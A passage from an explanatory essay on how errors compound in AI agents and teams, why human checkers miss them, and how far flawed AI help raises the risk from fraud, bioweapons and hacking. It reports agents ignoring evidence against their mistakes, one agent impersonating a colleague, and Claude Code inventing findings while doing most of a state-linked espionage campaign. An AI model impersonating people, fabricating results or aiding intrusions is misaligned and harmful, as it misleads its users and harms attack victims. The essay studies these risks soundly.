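A second checker that misses the same errors as the first would add nothing. The table also assumes that checkers never introduce an error into a correct step.

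The last column comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the longest job it can complete with probability s has about ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion: raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a short test, but it lets an agent finish jobs ten times as long.

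The illustration assumes that the agent is equally accurate at every step and never repairs a mistake, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

### When agents repair their mistakes

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recordings of agents browsing websites and editing documents. It found 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. One agent looking up flights typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem and reopened the airline's page. An agent that repairs half its errors would complete the 100-step job 61% of the time, the same rate as with the poor checker in the table.

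Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none, so an uncorrected mistake doesn't always ruin a job. Some of the gap is probably due to task difficulty, since agents are more likely both to repair mistakes and to finish when a task is easy.

Mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Nearly all the models got the first sum right. But among those that answered without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs within 15 turns. The researchers then varied how many wrong answers appeared in the record of a model's earlier turns. The more there were, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but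 models that reason before answering did not, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. The effect is therefore probably a smaller worry with the leading models of late 2026, which reason by default.

It is still unclear whether an agent's risk of failure rises or falls during a job. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggested that the risk might stay constant for each minute the work would take a person. Doubling a job's length would then square the chance of success, so 80% would become 64%. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord has since concluded that the risk probably declines as a job goes on, but Zhao shows that the usual curves of success against task length can't establish this. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per minute on half its tasks and a 10% risk on the rest. The risk on each task stays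 constant, but the average falls from 5.5% at the start to about 1.5% after 30 minutes, because most of the surviving runs are by then on the easier tasks.

An agent is more likely to repair a mistake when something outside the model exposes it. The agent looking for flights could see that it had the wrong page. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models that only review their own reasoning do not reliably become more accurate, and sometimes become less accurate. In one comparison it cites, GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors, presumably because the few it made were harder to spot.

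Outside evidence helps only if an agent acts on it. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The first mistake typically came 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

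Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The study covered only failures, so it can't measure how often agents catch their mistakes.

### From one agent to the next

Companies often divide a job among several agents, partly in the hope that they will check one another. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting one false statement, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in teams built with six popular software frameworks. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on it, including any reviewers. In teams with a supervisor, a mistake that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started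 with an ordinary worker reached only about 10% or 16% of them, depending on the framework.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread much as one would describe an epidemic. Early on, a false claim gains ground if

β × ρ > δ

where β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another's message, ρ measures how densely the agents are connected, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round. If five agents all read one another's messages, ρ is 4. For teams of this kind the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so the left side is 1.48, about 60 times the right. Halving the agents' credulity would not come close to stopping the spread. (The rule suits agents that talk back and forth. In a one-way chain, a mistake can reach everyone simply because each agent hands it to the next.)

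The test was severe because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are supposed to trust. Agents might be more likely to reject an ordinary hallucination. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains in which two or three models in turn revised an answer about a subject such as photosynthesis or black holes. In chains of three, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. As claims passed from one model to the next, 54.6% improved and 7.3% got worse. But factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models deleted correct statements or made them wrong.

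That is encouraging, but some of the improvement may reflect which model wrote the final answer rather than the checking itself. The average scores for each model exactly match those for each position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama 3 always went last in the chains of three.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs, and reported a 17-fold "error amplification". That figure measures extra work in the agents' logs, and failed tasks rose far less. A lone agent completed 46.6% of tasks on average. When several agents worked separately and a program simply joined their results, they completed 37.0%, so their failure rate was about 1.2 times the lone agent's. Teams with a coordinator that checked the work completed 46.3%, and teams that debated their answers completed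 47.7%.

On average, checking thus brought teams back to roughly the level of one agent, but took nearly four times as much computing. Results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, a coordinated team raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its members could study news, filings and operations separately. In a crafting game where each move depended on the one before, a coordinated team cut success from 56.8% to 28.2%.

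The final score of a team of AI agents does not show whether the agents corrected errors or made them worse. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents responded to mistakes in their input and used the results to predict which conditions would let errors through. Their predicted ranking correlated at 0.84 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A company could use such a test to identify the agent most likely to accept faulty input before a real mistake reaches it.

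The software around the agents can fail too. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. The surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Having a different model check the work may not remove shared blind spots, because different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

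Random choice is an unrealistic standard, because people and models both find some wrong answers more tempting than others. A few of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. Still, when the researchers used one model to mark the work of others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so the study's conclusion that voting does not help is too harsh. But the models averaged about 75%, and a majority of 15 would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent.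 The models' shared errors therefore removed most of the benefit of voting.

The models' confidence is little help in spotting these shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small exploratory test that models from OpenAI and Anthropic were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

Mistakes can spread across organisations that never communicate if they use the same model. Suppose 1,000 lenders each use a different system that wrongly rejects 1% of sound applicants. Someone rejected by one lender can try another. If all 1,000 use the same model, the error rate at each lender is still 1%, but every lender rejects the same people.

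Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated hiring with real CVs. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. Many of them may have been unsuitable, and 20 good human recruiters would also have rejected those applicants. The result shows how closely the models agreed, but not how many of the rejections were unfair.

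### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Errors can also cascade too fast for anyone to stop them. The standard example predates modern AI. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, described what happened in a 2013 order against the firm.

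A technician installing Knight's new trading software on eight servers missed one. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened, the eighth server started running Power Peg. An earlier change had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so the server kept sending orders for shares it had already bought or sold. It was handling only 212 customer orders, but it made more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second.

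Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. While searching for the cause, the engineers removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight lost about $170,000 for each second its engineers spent looking for the bug. Better review before the installation might have prevented the loss, but once trading began, only an automatic limit could have stopped it in time. The regulator faulted Knight for lacking such limits, which would have worked even if nobody understood the bug.

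### Why people miss mistakes

Companies often ask a person to check automated work, but people tend to rely on a machine's output even when they have the means to see that it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Some users also followed the aid's wrong instructions even though accurate gauges contradicted them.

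Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's errors, but they still miss many. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, all groups classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. The radiologists knew the study did not involve treating real patients, so they may have taken less care than usual, but the drop is very large.

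Checking also costs money. The shoe shop's agent makes a harmful error in 2% of refunds, and each error costs $50, so the expected loss is $1 per refund. If a clerk paid $20 an hour takes three minutes to check a refund, the check also costs $1. Once the error rate falls below 2%, even a perfect check costs more than it saves. It would then be sensible to stop checking, except that the average leaves out the rare enormous mistake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people also weigh the effort of checking. Volunteers solving mazes accepted fewer of an AI's wrong answers when an explanation made the answers easier to check.

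Language models make checking harder because their wrong answers are as well written as their right ones. A clerk's half-finished sum or hesitant note gives a manager a reason to look more closely. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how accurate a model's answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although the answers were no more accurate.

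Repeated requests also wear people down. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied reminders that a computer system showed to 112 clinicians. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made a clinician about 30% less likely to accept one. Users of coding agents see far more requests than those clinicians did, and Anthropic reports that people approve 93% of the requests made by Claude Code. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most of the requests are probably fine. But someone who has already approved 50 requests that morning is less likely to notice one they should refuse.

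All of these problems appear in court filings that cite cases that don't exist. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer filed a brief in 2023 with six cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had tried to check one of them by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025 and was growing by two or three a day. Many of the filings came from people without a lawyer. The database includes only the inventions that somebody caught.

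In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case, several lawyers in turn missed errors introduced by AI. One lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put its citations into a brief without checking them. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute, wrote that the brief had half persuaded him until he looked up the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Any of the lawyers could have found the problem in minutes, but they apparently all assumed that someone else had checked the citations.

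### Two scandals without a language model

In court, the opposing side has a reason to look for mistakes. Two welfare systems did far more damage because the people they harmed had so little chance of being heard. Neither system used a language model, and one relied on little more than simple division.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in earnest in 2016, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only annual totals, so the system divided each total by 26. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June. The system would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when she had no job, and bill her for money she did not owe. To dispute the bill, she might have to find payslips that were several years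 old.

Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. The automated system was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, according to Australian press reports. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was not a lawful way to establish a debt, and from 2017 a tribunal reached the same conclusion in several cases. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept using averaging until late 2019, when a test case reached the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in 2023.

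In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a program that learned from data to score applications for their risk of error or fraud. From 2013, staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021), in *Xenophobic Machines*, reports that the program treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk. The staff were supposed to be a check on the program, but they received no explanation of the scores and so could not tell why an application had been rated high-risk.

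Brauner and Chan attribute the false accusations to these risk profiles, but separate teams of officials also looked for fraud. Under the authority's reading of the law, a parent who had made a small mistake could have to repay the whole year's allowance. The sums often came to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

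Both systems made systematic errors, and thousands of complaints described the same fault. Officials treated each complaint as a separate dispute over a debt, and the appeals process let them settle cases one at a time without fixing the system. A more accurate model would have harmed fewer people, but so would a rule that suspended collection during an appeal.

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined more than 200 reported incidents and found only a weak connection between how capable an AI system was and the harm it did. Failures of human oversight were one of six ways the harm came about. The incidents come from a database that relies on news reports, so they are not a fair sample, but many involve simple systems that did serious damage.

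### When checking works

Human review can still be useful. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task, presumably because they could tell when to ignore it. Where the AI was better, people tended to make the result worse by overruling it when it was right. As models improve, a human reviewer will therefore add less in more and more fields, unless the reviewer has relevant information that the model lacks.

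Breast screening shows how much a well-designed combination of AI and human review can achieve. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, half received the usual care, with two radiologists reading every scan. For the other half, an AI system first scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk scans, two read the high-risk ones, and the radiologists made the final decision. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual care, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms.

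The radiologists in the earlier experiment did so badly because the researchers gave them wrong suggestions. In the Swedish trial, the AI was good at one narrow task, and the hospitals used its scores to direct attention to the scans that most needed it. They also compared this arrangement with ordinary care. Few companies make a similar comparison before they assign a person to approve an agent's work.

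Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions from an AI when they had to make their own decision before seeing the suggestion, or had to wait for it. Participants liked these designs least, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may well remove the features that help its reviewers catch errors.

Some checks compare an agent's claim with a source outside the model, so they don't depend on a reviewer's vigilance or on a second opinion that may share the agent's blind spots. A program can look up every citation in a legal database before a lawyer files a brief and reject any invented case, however convincing it looks. The shoe shop can check the agent's stock figure by counting its boots. These checks work only for claims that have such a source. A program can confirm that a cited case exists, but somebody has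 to read the case to find out whether it supports the lawyer's argument.

Where the work does need a person's judgement, an employer can at least measure how many errors that person catches. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of ordinary bags. The shoe shop could add a few deliberately wrong refunds to the clerk's queue each week, count how many the clerk approves, and withhold the money.

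## How much does flawed help add to what malicious people can do?

People who use AI to commit crimes get the same errors as the shoe shop does, but some of them can ignore most of the failures. If a fraudster uses AI to send a million messages and only 0.01% succeed, there are still 100 victims. The other 999,900 messages do the fraudster little harm, because most people just delete them. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon can't ignore failures in this way, because the job has many steps, some of which take weeks, and one mistake can ruin all the work that came before it.

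Researchers call the advantage that AI gives malicious people "uplift". Uplift is partial if it raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task without making success likely. How much partial uplift matters depends mainly on how much people lose when they fail and how many times they try.

### Fraud

AI that writes worse scam messages than a person can still help a fraudster if it sends enough of them. Suppose a fraudster writes 200 careful messages a day and fools 1% of the recipients, or two people. An AI system that sends 100,000 clumsier messages a day and fools 0.01% of the recipients would fool ten. (These figures are invented.) Hallucinations have led to fines for lawyers, but they hardly matter in scam messages, which are meant to be false.

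Sending more messages helps a fraudster only up to a point. Email providers block a lot of bulk mail. Some frauds also take weeks of conversation, so people who reply but never pay waste the fraudster's time. Language models can write the fraudster's side of these conversations too, though a clumsy message may put off a victim who was about to pay.

Marcus warned in 2023 that criminals had taken an interest in AI, and the FBI has since begun to count the losses. PPC Land reports that in 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. These accounted for 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints the center received and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses.

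The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. This doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative, because investment scams tend to involve large sums with or without AI, and they accounted for about $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a program wrote to them, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* quotes the bureau's warning that AI-generated content is "increasingly difficult to detect and easier to make". But a complaint that mentions AI doesn't show that the fraud would have failed without it, since the victim might have lost the same amount to a message written by a person.

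Reported losses of all kinds rose by 26% in 2025, or about $4.3 billion. Even if none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, they would explain only about a fifth of that rise. The FBI had not counted AI-related losses separately before, so its figures can't show how fast they are growing. The data are consistent with a modest contribution from AI, but also with a much larger one that victims didn't notice.

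### When every step has to work

Suppose a harmful project has six steps, and somebody without AI has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Their chance of completing the project is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. The table shows how different kinds of help would change that chance.

| | Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all six |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 1.6% |
| AI helps a little with every step | 60% | 4.7% |
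| AI solves one step completely | 100% on one, 50% on five | 3.1% |
| AI helps a little with five steps and misleads on one | 60% on five, 10% on one | 0.8% |
| AI helps a little with five steps, but one is impossible | 60% on five, 0% on one | 0% |
| No AI, but three tries at each step | 87.5% | 45% |

A little help with every step triples the chance of success because the gains multiply, but about 95 in 100 attempts still fail. The difference may never matter if only one person tries, but if 1,000 people try, about 47 succeed instead of 16.

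Because the chances of success at each step multiply, a user whose AI helps with five steps but misleads them on a sixth does worse than someone with no AI. If one step is impossible, perhaps because the user can't get the materials, help with the other five is useless.

Being able to try again makes the biggest difference in the table, but it helps only if failures set people back little and they notice them. A hacker who tries a wrong password learns at once that it doesn't work, while a beginner in a laboratory may not discover for weeks that something went wrong, and may never find out what.

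### Two trials in biology

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps beginners with real laboratory work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The only virus participants made was harmless.

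The researchers randomly divided the participants into two groups. One could use the internet but not AI. The other could also use the leading models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of their usual safety filters. The only laboratory training either group received was in safety, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

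With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which they had not planned to do, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may also have made success less likely.

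If AI had separately raised the chance of completing each of the three core tasks by a factor of 1.42, it would have nearly tripled the chance of completing all three. But in the researchers' model, the improvement for the whole core sequence was only a factor of 1.32, also with a wide range. Real gains may not multiply the way those in the table do, since AI can help a lot with one task and hardly at all with another.

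People with AI did get further through the work. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, and they grew cells about six days sooner. With more time, this progress might have led to more completed projects, or both groups might have got stuck in the same places.

As the trial went on, people with AI found it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to hold a tool or what healthy cells look like. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. But 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture to examine, and people who were better at using the models might have got more out of them.

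A real attacker would have a harder job in some respects, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But a real attacker could ask for help and study at home, which participants couldn't do, and a determined terrorist would presumably try harder than paid volunteers.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that the same generation of models helped much more with work that people could do at a computer. Novices answered difficult biology questions and worked on longer problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% with only the internet to just over 17% with AI, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. The paper reports that they were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio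 of odds, because 17% is only roughly three and a half times 5%.

Experts who used the internet but not AI took four of the eight sets of tasks, and novices with AI beat them on three of those four. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. On one long problem, AI made no clear difference. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper explaining the method, which probably left less for AI to add.

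The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On one set of questions about molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for novices using AI. Novices were also overconfident. When those using AI said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time.

It isn't surprising that AI helped much more with the test than with the laboratory work. A person can raise a test score by getting a few more questions right, but completing a laboratory project requires manual skill and success at every stage. Some people concluded from the low completion rates that the main obstacle was tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice. If so, better models would make little difference until they could teach that skill or operate the equipment themselves.

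### Bad advice as a protection

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was a large part of the problem. They and colleagues from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed what participants in the earlier laboratory trial had asked the models and written in their notebooks.

In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method before starting any work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but a closer look showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong items and then used those. Because only 12 people completed the task, the original count had made poor manual skill seem to be the main obstacle.

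According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, so the success rate for the manual work was 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count.

If all 60 had received good advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at the manual work. It also covers only one task, and someone who completed it could still have failed at the others.

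The errors of mid-2025 models therefore gave the public some protection, and more than the models' safeguards did. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of having had trouble with the models' safety restrictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may stop a malicious user better than a refusal, since a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A developer could in theory deliberately mislead users it suspects of malice, but it would also mislead every honest scientist it wrongly suspected, and those errors could be dangerous in a hospital or a vaccine laboratory.

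Accidental errors are becoming less of an obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found and cope much better with badly worded questions. The second improvement may matter more for beginners, who often don't know what to ask. Only another laboratory trial with people could measure whether better advice would help more beginners complete the work, but the 2025 result is now poor evidence of how much protection remains.

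### Would experts gain more?

Bad advice protects the public only if the user can't recognise it. A trained biologist would spot many of the errors that misled the novices and would know how to ask better questions. Some critics of the laboratory trial therefore think researchers should concentrate on how much AI helps experts. If experts benefit first, measuring their gains would also give an earlier warning. A government that waited for beginners to succeed in a trial might find that experts had been getting dangerous help for years.

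The backgrounds of past attackers support the critics to some extent. American investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. In the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, members with graduate degrees worked on biological weapons. Yet the cult's biological attacks are not known to have hurt anyone, so training did not enable its members to complete every step.

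The main argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one American in a million would kill a huge number of people if given the chance. That is about 300 people in a population of 300 million, but an average of only 0.2 among 200,000 biology PhDs. If a novice had a one in 10,000 chance of success and an expert one in ten, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.03 from the novices and 0.02 from the experts. These numbers are guesses, and small changes would reverse the order, but they show that neither group is obviously safe to ignore.

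People with some training may gain the most from flawed help. Suppose somebody has a 95% chance of success at five of the six steps but only 5% at the last, because of one gap in their knowledge. Their chance of completing the project is 3.9%. If AI raises their chance at the last step to 50%, their chance of completing the project rises tenfold, to 39%. A novice who gets a little help with every step starts with a much lower chance and only triples it. The person with some training also knows enough to reject bad advice on the five familiar steps, though perhaps not on the one where they need help.

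There is little laboratory evidence on how much experts or people with some training would gain from AI help. Experts differ so much that comparing two small groups could be misleading. Researchers could instead give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results.

### An espionage campaign that used AI

Hacking also takes many steps, but a hacker can usually repeat a failed step with little loss. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

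People chose the targets and approved the most important decisions. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results for two to ten minutes.

The AI often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But a hacker can check a password just by trying it, which is easier than checking advice about a laboratory procedure. Most such errors probably slowed the attackers without ruining the operation.

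If people had to supply only 10% to 20% of the usual effort, the same team could attack five to ten times as many targets. That is an upper limit, because some of the AI's work was useless and human hackers would not have done it.

Outside researchers were much less impressed. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get so much useful work from models that frustrate everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Many researchers compared AI to Metasploit, a hacking toolkit that people have used for decades. They said Metasploit was useful but did not make attacks much more severe. The article also raises the possibility that the hackers would have broken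 into more organisations by ordinary methods.

Tentler's doubt is hard to settle because Anthropic published few technical details. The company also had a commercial interest in the story, since it sells AI and recommended AI as a defence, but it was admitting that spies had used its own product to break into several organisations. The low success rate is a weaker objection, because a spy may need to get into only one valuable network, and 25 failures elsewhere matter little unless they expose the operation.

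The espionage case shows that AI did much of the work and that people could use it despite its errors. It doesn't show how much AI added, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have broken into without it. The biology trials had comparison groups, so they could measure uplift, though imprecisely.

### How competence has risen since

A year later, errors were much less of an obstacle to hacking, at least in simulations. The AI Security Institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which takes human professionals about 20 hours to complete. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. A later version succeeded in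 six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

If the 32 steps had been equally difficult and independent, raising the success rate at each step from about 96.3% to 98.4% would have been enough to double the completion rate. Long chains of steps protect the public well against an attacker who makes many mistakes, but that protection can disappear quickly as the error rate falls.

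The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy. It deliberately left no way in, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the network without human help in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the details.

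| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models tested their own theories about the network and built or repaired tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier simulations. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

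The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version. With an alert security team, one clumsy attempt could reveal the attacker and end the operation. Twelve successes in twelve runs are also too few to show near-perfect reliability, since a model that failed a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

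On a broader set of problems, the same generation of models fails more often. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. A 38% success rate might be enough for an attacker with many possible targets but too low for one who needs to enter a particular network.

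A model that breaks into a well-defended network every time is dangerous because it is competent, so Zero Energy does not support Marcus's argument about mediocre AI. The espionage campaign of 2025 is a better example of harm from flawed help. Models have moved quickly from flawed help to competence. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of hacking task a leading model could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since exceeded that trend.

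Criminals may be slower to change. In September, Sanabria (2026) wrote in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers were using AI where it works well, such as to improve fraudulent messages and copy websites, and for parts of some attacks. He had seen little evidence that they commonly used it to find unknown software flaws. They had little need to, since many organisations had not fixed flaws that were years old. But he expected criminals to adopt AI quickly if it could carry out a whole attack for them.

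For now, the companies that run the strongest models can refuse requests and ban users, as Anthropic did with the spies. They can't do this once somebody has downloaded an open-weight model, because it runs on the user's own computers. The AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the leading models at hacking, and the gap was smaller in later tests. The institute cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps. If they did, after the same delay as in 2025, people could download a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by the autumn of 2027.

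## Could unreliable AI cause a catastrophe, or would it be corrected first?

The best argument against Marcus is that people will fix, restrict or stop using an unreliable system whose faults are visible long before it can cause a catastrophe. Developers who can ban a malicious user can also repair or withdraw a product that keeps failing, and they have good reason to, because failures drive customers away.

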